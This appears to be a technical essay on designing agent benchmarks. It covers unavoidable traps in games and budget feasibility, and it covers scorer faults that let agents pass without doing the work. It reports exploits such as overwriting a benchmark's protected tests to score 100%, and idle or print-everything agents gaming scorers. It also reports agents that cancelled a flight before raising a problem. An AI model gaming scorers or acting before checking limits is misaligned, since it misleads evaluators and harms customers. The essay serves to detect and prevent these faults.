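Good strategies do this by testing first letters before the shared ending turns green. SALET tests for S, L and E, which separates SIGHT, LIGHT and EIGHT from the other IGHT words. If only its T turns green, six of the nine are still possible, with five guesses left. The player must keep the T at the end but can use the other four positions to test more letters.

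Opening with LIGHT in hard mode is riskier. If the last four letters turn green, eight possible words remain with five guesses left, so V* is 5/8. At least three of the 2,315 possible answers, or 0.13%, are certain to be lost, so the danger looks tiny before the game responds to the opening. A tester who tried the opening on a few dozen words would probably not see it fail.

Rules of thumb often miss dangers of this size. Greenberg (2026), in *Effective Wordle Heuristics*, tested programs that choose each guess by how well it sorts the remaining words, without looking further ahead. The tests used a stricter version of hard mode, in which every guess must be a word that could still be the answer. The best of these programs on the original list opened with TRACE and averaged 3.53 guesses, but it failed to find about eight of the 2,315 words within six guesses. An exhaustive search found a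 strategy opening with SCAMP that always wins within five guesses, though it averages 3.72. A leaderboard based on average guesses would therefore rank the TRACE program higher, even though it sometimes fails.

A trap is "avoidable" here if some policy avoids it, even if that policy is very hard to find. Greenberg's search for the SCAMP strategy ran for about three weeks, and no person could do it in their head. The strategy also relies on knowing the list of possible answers. An agent that knows only that the answer is an English word has less information, so its V* may be lower.

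The guarantee is also specific to one list. By July 2023, *The New York Times* had expanded its answer list to 3,158 words. In normal mode, an exact strategy still wins every game within six guesses, with an average of 3.55. In the stricter hard mode, the best of Greenberg's quick programs finds 98.7% of the words within six guesses. Without an exact hard-mode solution for this list, we can't tell whether a better strategy would find the rest.

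Taking away moves can never raise V*, because a player without the restriction could make the same guesses. It can still help a player who would otherwise choose badly. Bhambri and colleagues tested one simple strategy that always picks the guess expected to yield the most information. After opening with SALET, it averaged 3.611 guesses in normal mode and 3.608 in hard mode. The strategy therefore did very slightly better in hard mode, although perfect play does worse there.

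PuzzCulture's *The Fastest Way to Wordle* reports a similar pattern among people. In a *New York Times* analysis of 730 million games, players in hard mode needed fewer turns on average. This is weak evidence that the rule itself helps, because better players may be more likely to choose hard mode.

### Forced guesses in Minesweeper

Minesweeper has traps that no strategy can avoid. The player opens cells on a grid, some of which hide mines. A safe cell shows how many of its neighbours contain mines, and opening a mine loses the game. Louf (2025), in *Phase transition for Minesweeper*, identifies the smallest arrangement away from the edge of the board that logic can't resolve. It has six mines. The player can work out the four at the corners, marked M here, but not the two among the cells marked with question marks:

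```
M 2 2 M
2 ? ? 2
2 ? ? 2
M 2 2 M
```

Each 2 touches one corner mine, so it must also touch exactly one hidden mine. Each row and each column of the hidden block therefore contains one mine, and the two mines lie on one diagonal or the other. Both arrangements fit every number on the board and are equally likely. The count of remaining mines doesn't help, because both arrangements have two. The player has a 50% chance of losing whichever hidden cell they open.

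The mines were in this arrangement before the first move, so the player found the trap during the run but didn't create it. V* at the start already included the risk that the board would contain such a block, and it fell to a half or less when the player found the block. Louf proves that if a large board contains k of these blocks, no algorithm can win with a probability much above 2^−k. Three blocks would limit the probability to about 12.5%.

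In hard-mode Wordle, nine guesses would be enough to try all the words ending in IGHT, so the trap comes from the hard-mode rule and the guess limit together. The Minesweeper player would face the same 50% risk even with unlimited moves, because the run ends at the first mine.

Forced guesses become almost inevitable on large Minesweeper boards if the mines are dense enough. Louf shows that the critical density of mines shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6) for a board with n cells, so halving it takes 64 times as many cells. As the board grows, every algorithm's chance of winning approaches zero well above that density, while a fast algorithm almost always wins well below it. The theorem doesn't give a win rate for the sizes people usually play, where the edges matter more and three mines near a corner can be enough to force a guess.

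A lost guess in Minesweeper can be partly the player's fault. When no cell is certainly safe, some are often less risky than others, and choosing a riskier one without a good reason is a mistake. minesweeper.now's *Win-condition reality check* advises players to call a loss unavoidable only after checking that the candidate cells were equally likely to hide a mine in the layouts that fit all the numbers. This check covers only the last decision, because an earlier mistake could still have lowered the chance of winning.

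The share of luck over a whole game is much harder to work out in Minesweeper than in Wordle. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) cites figures for a 2012 solver that won 80.2% of games on an 8×8 board with 10 mines, 74.4% on a 16×16 board with 40, and 38.7% on a 16×30 board with 99. V* at the start must be at least as high as any player's true win rate, so these results give a lower bound for it. The solver lost 61.3% of games on the largest board, but the results don't show how many of those a perfect player would have won.

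An exact answer may be impractical to compute for large boards. *The computational complexity of Minesweeper* (de Bondt, 2012) proves that playing with the highest chance of success is PP-hard. That makes it at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for most settings of its variables, a problem with no known efficient method.

Game designers can avoid the question by changing which boards they use. For example, minesweeper.now has a mode that rejects any layout on which its solver would have to guess. *Complexity of Planar Graph Orientation Consistency, Promise-Inference, and Uniqueness* (2024) similarly defines a solvable position as one from which the player can open every safe cell without relying on luck.

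The same paper mentions a harsher rule in the game *14 Minesweeper Variants*. In expert mode, if the player opens a cell that isn't provably safe, the game moves the mines so that the player loses. Under that rule, V* for the block above would be zero instead of a half.

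## When does a stopping rule or scorer guarantee success?

Traps hold down a capable agent's score, but the rules of a run can also raise the score of an agent that can't do the work. These forced successes are easier to overlook than traps because people have little reason to read the log of a passed task.

### Enough tries

Suppose a run ends at the first success and a wrong attempt costs only one try. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

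```
P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Tries | 1% a try | 5% a try | 20% a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 89.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds on 5% of single tries passes 92% of the time when given fifty tries. An agent that succeeds on 20% of single tries leads it by 15 points on one try, 49 points over ten, and 8 points over fifty, where both agents look strong.

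The formula assumes that tries are independent. An agent that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest also averages 5% a try, but it still solves only 5% of tasks after fifty tries. Whenever p differs between tasks, the true success rate is lower than the formula gives for the average p, unless the agent learns from its failures.

Whether 92% is misleading depends on the question. An attacker who can try a lock fifty times does get in 92% of the time. But 5% is a better estimate of how often the agent gets the job right when nobody checks each attempt.

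### Enough answers

If a task has N possible answers and the harness marks each try right or wrong, an agent that never repeats an answer is certain to succeed within N tries. For example, if a key is behind one of ten doors, a budget of ten openings is enough to find it.

If a task has twenty possible answers, an agent that guesses at random and forgets its earlier guesses has a 5% chance of being right on each try. It passes 64% of the time with twenty tries and 92% with fifty. An agent that crosses off wrong answers is certain to pass by the twentieth try. With a budget of twenty, the task therefore tests whether an agent can keep a list, regardless of what it was meant to test. A stopping rule can prevent this by ending the run at the first wrong answer, as an irreversible commitment does in *DetourBench*. Guessing then succeeds 5% of the time under any budget.

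### Doing nothing

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline or shop customer. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for certain text. Some customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that ignored the customer would pass the same database check, because it would also change nothing.

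Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested an agent that ends every conversation immediately in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. A second agent, which printed all the data it had, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks. It passed more tasks than the first because the scorer only searched its reply for a short piece of text, so printing everything worked as an exhaustive search in one step.

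Repeating the tasks doesn't reveal the problem. τ-bench measures reliability as the share of tasks an agent passes in all k attempts, which usually falls as k rises. The idle agent does the same thing each time, so its score stays at 38% for any k and it looks unusually reliable.

Princeton's leaderboard for these tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists 26 runs of models released in 2025. The best scored 56%, and the idle agent's 38% would have ranked fourteenth, ahead of thirteen of the runs.

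### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items, most of them under two tests. *Task validity* requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. *Outcome validity* requires that a positive result from the scorer means the agent did the task. The remaining items cover reporting. Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

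Several of these faults let an agent pass without the relevant ability:

- SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. Swapping in a test that always passes gave a score of 100% with no job done.
- WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has some tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". The language model that graded replies accepted a blank one, so an idle agent passed 4.4% of tasks.
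- KernelBench, on code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because the live websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

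The do-nothing result can reasonably be read as a failure of either task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues use it as their example of poor task validity, yet their detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks on all ten task-validity items and records the fault under outcome validity. The task is too easy if success only requires an unchanged database, but if success requires a justified refusal, the task is fine and the scorer fails to check for one. The second reading suggests the more useful repair, which is to keep the task and score the refusal.

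### What has been patched

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. The benchmark had counted one kind of database attack as successful whenever the command SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the command never ran. Another attack was too easy because agents could reach a supposedly external server from inside their own network. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points.

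τ-bench has had several rounds of repair, mostly for other faults. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and missing details in the retail ones, such as a request to pay by credit card from a customer with several cards, and released a corrected version. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later release from the company behind the benchmark, fixes wrong expected actions and ambiguities and tightens the scoring criteria.

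The effect on an idle agent depends on the domain. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 version includes a language-model check of statements about the conversation in 112 of the 114 retail tasks, but only 40 tasks contain any statements to check. The airline tasks still use the old database check and required text, so an idle agent can still pass any airline task that needs no text and no change to the database. Its current score could differ from 38%, because the release also edited some tasks.

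*τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes Princeton's cleaned airline set, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks. The listed reasons for dropping the others include wrong answer keys, unclear instructions, and past dates that made the requested action impossible. Being passable by doing nothing is not a listed reason, so the idle agent's score on the remaining 26 tasks must be measured separately.

### When doing nothing is right

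Rewarding inaction on these tasks is arguably correct, although passing them shows very little. An airline's agent should leave a non-refundable ticket alone, and a benchmark without such tasks would favour agents that always act. The tasks also catch some mistakes, since any τ-bench run that scored below 38% must have failed at least one task that the idle agent passes.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built a benchmark that deals with this by pairing tasks. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should carry out and a near-copy it should decline, with one change to the request, the tools or the environment. The agent earns credit only if it gets both right. One that always acts and one that always refuses each score zero. If an agent ignores the content and acts with probability q, it gets both right with probability

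```
q · (1 − q) ≤ 1/4
```

so random behaviour can't score above 25%.

To decline a task, the agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification; silence doesn't count. A language model judges the agent's final reply. For tasks that require changing the environment, the software also checks whether the agent made the change, which catches agents that act first and refuse afterwards. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat, some models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and only then reported the problem.

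The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 scored below 50%. Language models generated the tasks, though three human annotators each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

The same control would work for the airline tasks. The benchmark could pair a customer who has a non-refundable ticket with an otherwise identical customer whose ticket is refundable. The idle agent would pass only one task in each pair and so score zero.

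### Waiting for the deadline

A known deadline can make two different ways of stopping look the same. Suppose an agent's search tool has broken. The agent could notice that the results are useless and answer from memory, or it could keep searching until its last allowed action and then answer from memory. If the scorer doesn't penalize extra searches, both approaches can give the same answer and earn the same score. Knowing the deadline lets the agent wait without losing points, but doesn't guarantee that its answer is right.

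In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that each required two facts. The agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts, and had eight actions, including the final answer. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph that belonged to another question. In the six conditions, the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result onwards. Neither leaving at the first bad result nor staying to the end was right in all six.

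The researchers asked each agent to judge every result on a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't affect the run. The agents judged a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and, without intervention, ran out of actions on 282 of them. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

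At first the prompt mentioned neither the budget nor the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so searching on could have been reasonable. The researchers then stated both, added a countdown, and told the agents that they could answer from memory. On a permanently failing tool, three small models now gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the very last action. In another condition, the harness itself enforced a stop by leaving the agent no option but to answer after five useless verdicts in a row. These were the average success rates over the six conditions:

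| Model | Budget not stated | Budget stated | Stop enforced after five useless results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |

Stating the budget did about as well as enforcing a stop based on the evidence, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. A reader couldn't tell from these scores alone which agents were responding to the evidence.

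When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the models that knew their budget typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth when a tool was failing. They made about twice as many calls but were right no more often. With the enforced stop, doubling the budget didn't change when the models typically answered.

Zhang and colleagues also devised a test that works with a single budget. At a given step, it compares how often an agent answers when every result so far has looked useless with how often it answers when the latest looked useless but an earlier one looked useful. Because both rates are measured at the same step, the number of steps used can't explain the difference. The first rate minus the second was between −0.10 and −0.20 for the three small models that knew their budget, and between +0.33 and +0.37 with the enforced stop. A negative value can be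 reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer, but it isn't evidence that a growing run of useless results led the agent to stop.

Comparing long runs of failures with short ones without fixing the step would have given a score of +0.5 to a simulated agent that always answers at the sixth action, because long runs occur late. This agent scores zero on the fixed-step test.

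Most conditions used small open models and artificial failures, so the stopping rates may not apply to stronger agents or real tools. Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without help, but it still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. Inferring good stopping from a good score is a problem with any model.

### Running agents that ought to fail

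Designers can look for forced successes by running trivial agents with the same budget, stopping rule and scorer as the real ones:

| Trivial agent | What it does | What a high score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Stops at once or submits a blank answer | The starting state or a blank reply passes |
| Random | Takes valid actions at random | Many tries or a lenient scorer make up for lack of skill |
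| Exhaustive | Tries or lists every possible answer | There are too few answers for the budget, or the scorer accepts lists |
| Always-wait | Uses every step but the last, then answers without regard to what it found | The agent doesn't need the evidence |

The random agent has to have the same budget as the agents being tested, because the budget determines how much guessing and exhaustive search can achieve. A random agent's 5% score with one try is little evidence of how it would score on a benchmark that allows fifty.

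An agent that does nothing or acts at random detects only some faults. *CFAgentBench* (2026), on construction finance, reports that a do-nothing agent scores zero on all forty of its tasks, and concludes that none is solvable by accident. The result rules out success by inaction, but a random or exhaustive agent might still pass. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), which tests robots' memory, reports that random movements scored zero on 89 of its 90 tasks, but notes that this doesn't limit what a robot could score by handling objects well while remembering nothing. For tasks that require choosing one of k objects, it therefore adds a second baseline of 1/k, which averages 35.3 successes over 140 attempts.

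Trivial agents are most useful before a benchmark's release, when designers can still act on the results. *CogArena* (2026), which runs agents through behavioural experiments, included a script that presses random valid keys. After the first runs, *CogArena* tightened two measures, dropped one and replaced another because random key presses passed them too easily. *BIABench* (2026), which covers the analysis of microscope images, checks both ends of its scale by scoring perfect submissions and submissions that contain no analysis.

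It also helps to run the harness without a language model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, did this for ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. A fixed script scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. The harness handled retries, duplicates and submission for every model, and the scorer checked the form of the records without comparing them with the true ones. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. Correcting the scorer alone left all the models tied because the harness still handled retries, duplicates and submission. When the models also had to handle these tasks themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to 0.974.

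Few benchmarks publish such baselines. Of the ten that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, had anything similar. It reported results from a search engine.

The highest score any trivial agent reaches is the floor for interpreting other scores. *Agent in a Bottle* builds this floor into its scoring by filling in missing answers with uninformative ones and measuring each model's gain over them. A floor for the whole benchmark still doesn't show how many tasks requiring action a real agent passed, because the agent may fail tasks that a trivial one passes. The best airline run on Princeton's leaderboard passed 28 of 50 tasks, and the idle agent passes 19. The run therefore passed between 9 and 28 of the 31 tasks that require action, or 29% to 90% of them. Only separate results for the two groups of tasks would narrow the range.

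## How can designers check that a task fits its budget?

An agent that ought to fail, such as one that does nothing, can expose a task that is too easy to pass. To find a task that is too hard for its budget, designers need the opposite: a solver that ought to succeed. Four checks of this kind need no AI agent. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
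|---|---|---|
| A reference solution passes | The scorer accepts at least one solution | Whether that solution fits the budget |
| A reference solution passes within the agent's budget | Someone who knows the solution can finish in time | Whether an agent could also find the solution in time |
| Exhaustive search finds the full-information minimum | The fewest steps possible with complete knowledge | How many more steps it takes to find things out |
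| A solver with only the agent's information computes V* | The best chance of success that any agent has | Whether a particular agent comes close to it |

### Reference solutions

A *reference solution* is a recorded sequence of actions that passes the task's own scorer. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives rules for writing one, based on work on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks. Someone who knows exactly what to do should be able to finish within the task's time and resource limits. The reference solution should also work the way an agent would have to. If the task is to find out why a server keeps failing, the solution should run diagnostic commands before it applies the repair. A script that goes straight to the repair may depend on something only the task's author knows, like a decryption script that already contains the key.

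Such a script also understates the budget an agent needs, because it skips the diagnosis. If the diagnosis takes twenty commands and the repair takes three, the script fits easily into a budget of ten, but an agent with that budget could succeed only by guessing the fault.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), on agents that operate phones through text commands, sets two requirements to prevent this. The reference solution must pass the benchmark's scorer when replayed on a freshly reset device with the agent's own tools. It must also be possible to write the solution from the device's state and the stated goal alone. For example, if the task asks for a number, the solution has to compute it from data on the device.

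Neither requirement tests the budget, but *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) ran its reference solutions under a time limit that agents also face. Agents in this benchmark handle web links and login tokens that expire on a simulated clock. The reference solutions ran under the same clock on ten random variants of each of the 33 tasks, and all 330 runs passed. The expiry times are therefore feasible for a solver that already knows the right calls. The runs are weaker evidence about the separate ten-minute limit on real time, because a script spends none of that time generating text.

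A proof that a task has a solution may also not show that the solution fits the budget. *VeriWorld* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, in 3D environments. For one family of mazes, the researchers supply machine-checked proofs that the goal can be reached, but they note that none of their checks certifies completion within the step budget.

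The reference solution also has to fit the budget when measured in the budget's own units. Zheng and colleagues ran some agents with one move per call to the model and others with three to six. A 60-move route fits into 50 calls at three moves per call, but not at one. Even when both groups had the same number of moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57% of the mazes with one move per call and 93% with several. Designers therefore need to repeat the check whenever they change how an agent acts.

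### The Terminal-Bench audit

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026), which Bercovich also worked on, audited what reference solutions can establish in practice. It examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, with 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Of these tasks, 125 had no honest pass, meaning a pass by an ordinary agent rather than by a reference solution, an empty submission or an agent told to pass by any available route.

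The audit applied its checks in a fixed order and put each task in the first category that fitted:

| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure-limited | Technical faults caused at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploit | There is strong evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the scorer | 4 |
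| Certified unsolved | Every recorded run of the reference solution passes | 78 |
| Uncertified | The record doesn't establish that the task is solvable | 21 |

On a leaderboard, all 125 tasks have the same score of zero. Agents failed *iron-codex* in 33 runs although the reference solution passes, which is evidence that the task is difficult. They also failed *pipeline-tied-weights* in all 18 runs, but that isn't evidence of difficulty because every run broke down for technical reasons before any real work began.

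For 53 of the 78 tasks, the "certified" label rests on a single recorded run of the reference solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say the label doesn't prove that a task is intrinsically hard or that the scorer would accept every valid solution. It also doesn't show that agents failed at the part meant to be difficult, since some may have put most of their effort into installing software.

The label also leaves the budget largely unchecked. The audit has no category for limits that are too tight for someone without the author's knowledge, so a task with such a limit could still be among the 78. Agents did a lot of work in their failed runs on *iron-codex*, producing a median of about 275,000 tokens, but this doesn't show whether more work would have helped.

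### Searching for the shortest solution

If a reference solution is longer than the budget, a shorter one may still exist. Designers can sometimes construct tasks so that they know the shortest solution in advance. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), on web agents, generates shortest solutions from templates and replays each one to confirm that it works. *DetourBench* instead finds the minimum by exhaustive search, so the result doesn't depend on the author spotting every shortcut.

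The search needs an exact description of the task's state. In *DetourBench*, the state consists of the records the agent has opened, the credentials it has collected, and whether the task is active, has succeeded, or has ended in a wrong commitment. An action becomes available once the agent has opened the record that lists it and met any other prerequisites. It then stays available while the task is active, and the agent can use it without retracing its steps.

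Breadth-first search starts from the initial state and lists every state reachable in one access, then every new state reachable in two, and so on. It covers all shorter routes before any longer one, so the first successful route it finds uses the minimum number of accesses, L.

For example, suppose an agent must open the contract and the supplier's record, in either order, before it can approve an invoice. After one access, it has opened one of the two documents. After two, it can have opened both, and it can approve the invoice with the third, so L is 3.

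*DetourBench* multiplies L by 1.5 and rounds up to get the budget:

```
B = ⌈1.5 × L⌉
```

The invoice task would get five accesses, because 1.5 × 3 is 4.5, which rounds up to five. The full rule replaces L with a larger number if collecting all the evidence for an informed decision takes longer than the shortest solution. In the released tasks the two lengths are always equal, because an agent can't finish without opening the necessary evidence.

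Running the same search from the point where an agent stopped gives the *residual work*, R, the fewest further accesses that would have led to success. An agent that opened only the contract has an R of 2. After an irreversible wrong commitment, R has no finite value because no number of further accesses is enough. In every other unfinished run, R is finite because opening a record never makes success unreachable, though R may exceed the number of accesses the agent has left.

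The search is fast on these tasks, which have 16 to 62 records and pages each. It typically generated 87 states and took less than a millisecond. The largest search generated 13,541 states and took about a quarter of a second. Larger tasks could be much harder to search, because the state includes the set of opened records, and each additional record can double the number of possible sets.

### Poor searching or too small a budget?

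The 95 failed runs that exhausted the budget in *DetourBench*'s longer tasks ended a median of three accesses from the goal. The agents may have searched badly, or the budget may have been too small for anyone without hindsight. Residual work can't distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes complete knowledge of the task.

The content of the runs doesn't settle the question either. Repeated and invalid accesses made up only 7.6% of the steps in the failed runs, so the agents mostly opened valid records that they hadn't seen before. They may have been sensibly checking similar candidates, or reading documents that they should have known to skip. *DetourBench* doesn't show which, because it has no reference policy with the same information as the agents. It also tested only one multiplier.

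The invoice task shows how the problem arises. Suppose there are several supplier records that look equally plausible, and the agent can tell which one is right only by opening it. The full-information solver still opens the right one first, so neither L nor the budget changes. An agent without that knowledge needs one access for the contract and one for the approval, which leaves three for finding the supplier:

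| Plausible supplier records | Full-information minimum | Budget | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 30% |

The ten-door task, where the same rule gives a budget of two and V* is 20%, is the extreme case.

An experiment in *DetourBench* shows how much agents' results can change while the minimum, L, stays the same. Four models worked on 40 problems in two versions. One version opened with a sentence about a view of the records at a particular date. The other omitted it, but the view was still available. Both versions had the same links between records, correct answers and L. Without the sentence, agents used the view much less often and their success rate fell by 41 percentage points. A budget check based on L would give both versions the same result.

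The successful runs are better evidence about the budgets on the longer tasks. Each of the 25 tasks had at least six successes in 15 runs, so all of them could be solved within their budgets. Claude Opus 5 passed 24 of the 25 in all three attempts without knowing the hidden information. Most of the weaker models' failures were therefore probably due to poor searching.

This evidence is limited because the tasks are frozen, so an agent that happens to open the right candidate first may do so on every attempt. *DetourBench* also kept only tasks that separated the models by success rate or number of accesses, which excludes any task that every model failed. The high success rates therefore can't show how often the 1.5 rule produces impossible budgets in general.

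### When a different rule ends the run

A larger multiplier doesn't help if another part of the stopping rule ends the run first. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) also used breadth-first search to find the shortest solution to each of 50 mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates. They set the cap at three times the minimum and ran each of three vision-language models once per maze.

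The models solved the maze in six of the 150 runs. A stall detector ended another 139 after the agent went 30 consecutive steps without moving, picking anything up or operating a mechanism. Only the remaining five runs reached the cap.

The stall detector is unlikely to end a good policy's run. An agent can turn to face any direction in two steps and has only six actions to choose from, so it should need far fewer than 30 steps to change something. In failed runs, 91% of Claude Opus 4.8's last 30 actions drove it into a wall. Stopping such runs saves money, but then nobody can tell whether the agent would have recovered before reaching the cap.

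The detector also affects short mazes differently from long ones, because its stall limit is fixed at 30 steps while the cap grows with the difficulty of the maze. The limit is half the cap for a maze with a 20-action solution, but only an eighth for one with an 80-action solution.

As in *DetourBench*, the minimum assumes knowledge that the agents lacked. They could see the whole maze, but nobody told them what the switches did or how many steps they had. None of the 105 runs in mazes with a switch and gate succeeded. In 38 of those runs, the agent stood on a working switch but did not take the one action that would have opened the gate and given it a chance to discover the rule.

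Poor perception probably explains many of the other failures. On 15 separate mazes, the models succeeded in 27 of 45 runs when given the image and a text description of the current state, but in only five of 45 when given the image alone, as they were in the main test.

Guruprasad and colleagues also confirmed that no single interaction with a decoy, such as a wrong key, could make a maze unsolvable partway through a run. This check doesn't rule out a harmful combination of two interactions, or a detour that leaves the maze solvable but uses up the remaining steps.

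### Solving the task without hindsight

The strongest check is to calculate V* backward. The solver has only the information the agent has, so it tracks every state that is still possible and its probability, rather than the true state.

In Wordle, a solver that knows the word needs one guess, so a limit of 1.5 times the minimum, rounded up, would allow two. A player who doesn't know the word can get at most 3^5 = 243 different responses to the first guess, and then has one guess left. Two guesses could find at most 243 of the 2,315 possible answers, or 10.5%. The real limit of six is enough for the best strategy to win every time.

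*Finding a Winning Strategy for Wordle is NP-complete* (Rosenbaum, 2022) describes a solver that works with the list of words that still fit the clues. For each possible guess, it groups the remaining words by the response they would produce. The player can guarantee a win with g guesses left if some guess makes every group winnable with g − 1. The method never uses the hidden word, so its answer applies to a real player who knows the same dictionary.

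*Bellman Language Models* (2026) measures the cost of missing information in a simulated coding task, where each action takes a known number of minutes:

| Who chooses the actions | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| A controller that knows the hidden state | 18.8 minutes |
| A policy computed from the true probabilities, without knowing the hidden state | 29.9 minutes |
| A language model | 32.2 to 33.0 minutes |

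The language model lost 13 to 14 minutes compared with the controller that knew the hidden state. About 11 of those minutes, roughly four fifths, came from having to infer the hidden state, and only the remaining two or three can be attributed to the model's decisions. Someone who compared the model only with that controller would wrongly attribute the whole loss to its decisions.

The same figures show that a cap can seem generous and still be tight. A cap of one and a half times 18.8 minutes would be 28.2 minutes, which is less than the computed policy's average of 29.9 and would probably cut off many of its runs.

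### The limits of proof

No known method can quickly run this check on every task. Lokshtanov and Subercaseaux (2022) studied a form of Wordle in which the dictionary can contain any set of words. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player can always find the word within a given number of guesses. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve such problems in general.

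The result holds even for five-letter words. It is also NP-hard to estimate the smallest sufficient number of guesses to within a factor of 1 + 1/390, or about a quarter of a percent. V* equals 1 exactly when a guaranteed win exists, so computing V* is at least as hard as deciding whether such a win exists.

Some individual tasks may still be tractable, because the proofs rely on an alphabet that can grow with the dictionary. If the alphabet or the number of guesses is fixed, the time needed grows only as a power of the dictionary's size, although the power can be large. This is consistent with the published game, which has been solved exactly but took days of computing.

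Checking a strategy can be much easier than finding one. Rosenbaum represents a winning strategy as a tree, with a guess at each point and a branch for each response. The tree needs fewer than twice as many points as there are possible answers, so 4,629 points are enough for the original list of 2,315 answers. A designer who finds such a strategy can publish it as proof that the budget is sufficient, and anyone can check it quickly. In general, no similarly short proof is known for showing that a budget is too small.

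### What designers can do instead

Designers can often avoid the full calculation, for example by building small versions of a task with the same structure and solving those exactly. The invoice task is small enough to solve by hand, and it shows that the number of lookalikes matters more than the multiplier. A small version can't establish V* for the full task, but it can reveal a faulty budget rule before anyone applies the rule to hundreds of tasks.

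Designers can also find upper and lower bounds on V*. In the ten-door task, the first opening has two possible results and leaves one more opening, so the counting limit gives an upper bound of 2/10. Opening any two different doors achieves 2/10, which is therefore also a lower bound. Since the bounds match, V* is 2/10, and no backward calculation is needed.

Any working solution gives an upper bound on L, the length of the shortest solution, but it doesn't give a lower bound, because a shorter solution may exist. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems make this distinction on two levels of a game from ARC-AGI-3. They set the budgets at 18 and 35 units, each one unit below the true minimum. On the first level, GPT-6 Astra found a route that used 22 units and wrongly treated that as the minimum. A designer who made the same mistake would reject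 a budget of 20 as too small, even though the level can be solved in 19.

To prove a lower bound, one can assign a number, Φ, to every state of the task. The number must be zero or less at the goal, and no move may reduce it by more than the move costs:

```
Φ(state) ≤ cost of move + Φ(next state)     for every legal move
Φ(goal) ≤ 0
therefore L ≥ Φ(start)
```

On a grid where each move shifts the agent by one square, Φ can be the number of rows plus the number of columns between the agent and the exit. If that sum is 19 at the start and the budget is 18, every route is too long, and the designer can prove this without finding the shortest one.

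Pan and colleagues' system learned the game's rules by playing and then produced a proof of impossibility in all six of its runs. A computer checked every step of each proof. The proofs were valid for the learned rules, but in two runs those rules left out moves that the real game allowed, so the minimum costs were too high. Designers who have the game's code don't need to learn its rules, but they run the same risk if they simplify a task to analyse it.

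When a task is too large for exact search, designers can get a lower bound on V* by running a strong search program with the agent's observations and budget. If the program passes 60 of 100 randomly generated versions of the task, the average V* across such versions is at least about 50%, allowing for sampling error. A low score is less informative, because the program itself might be weak.

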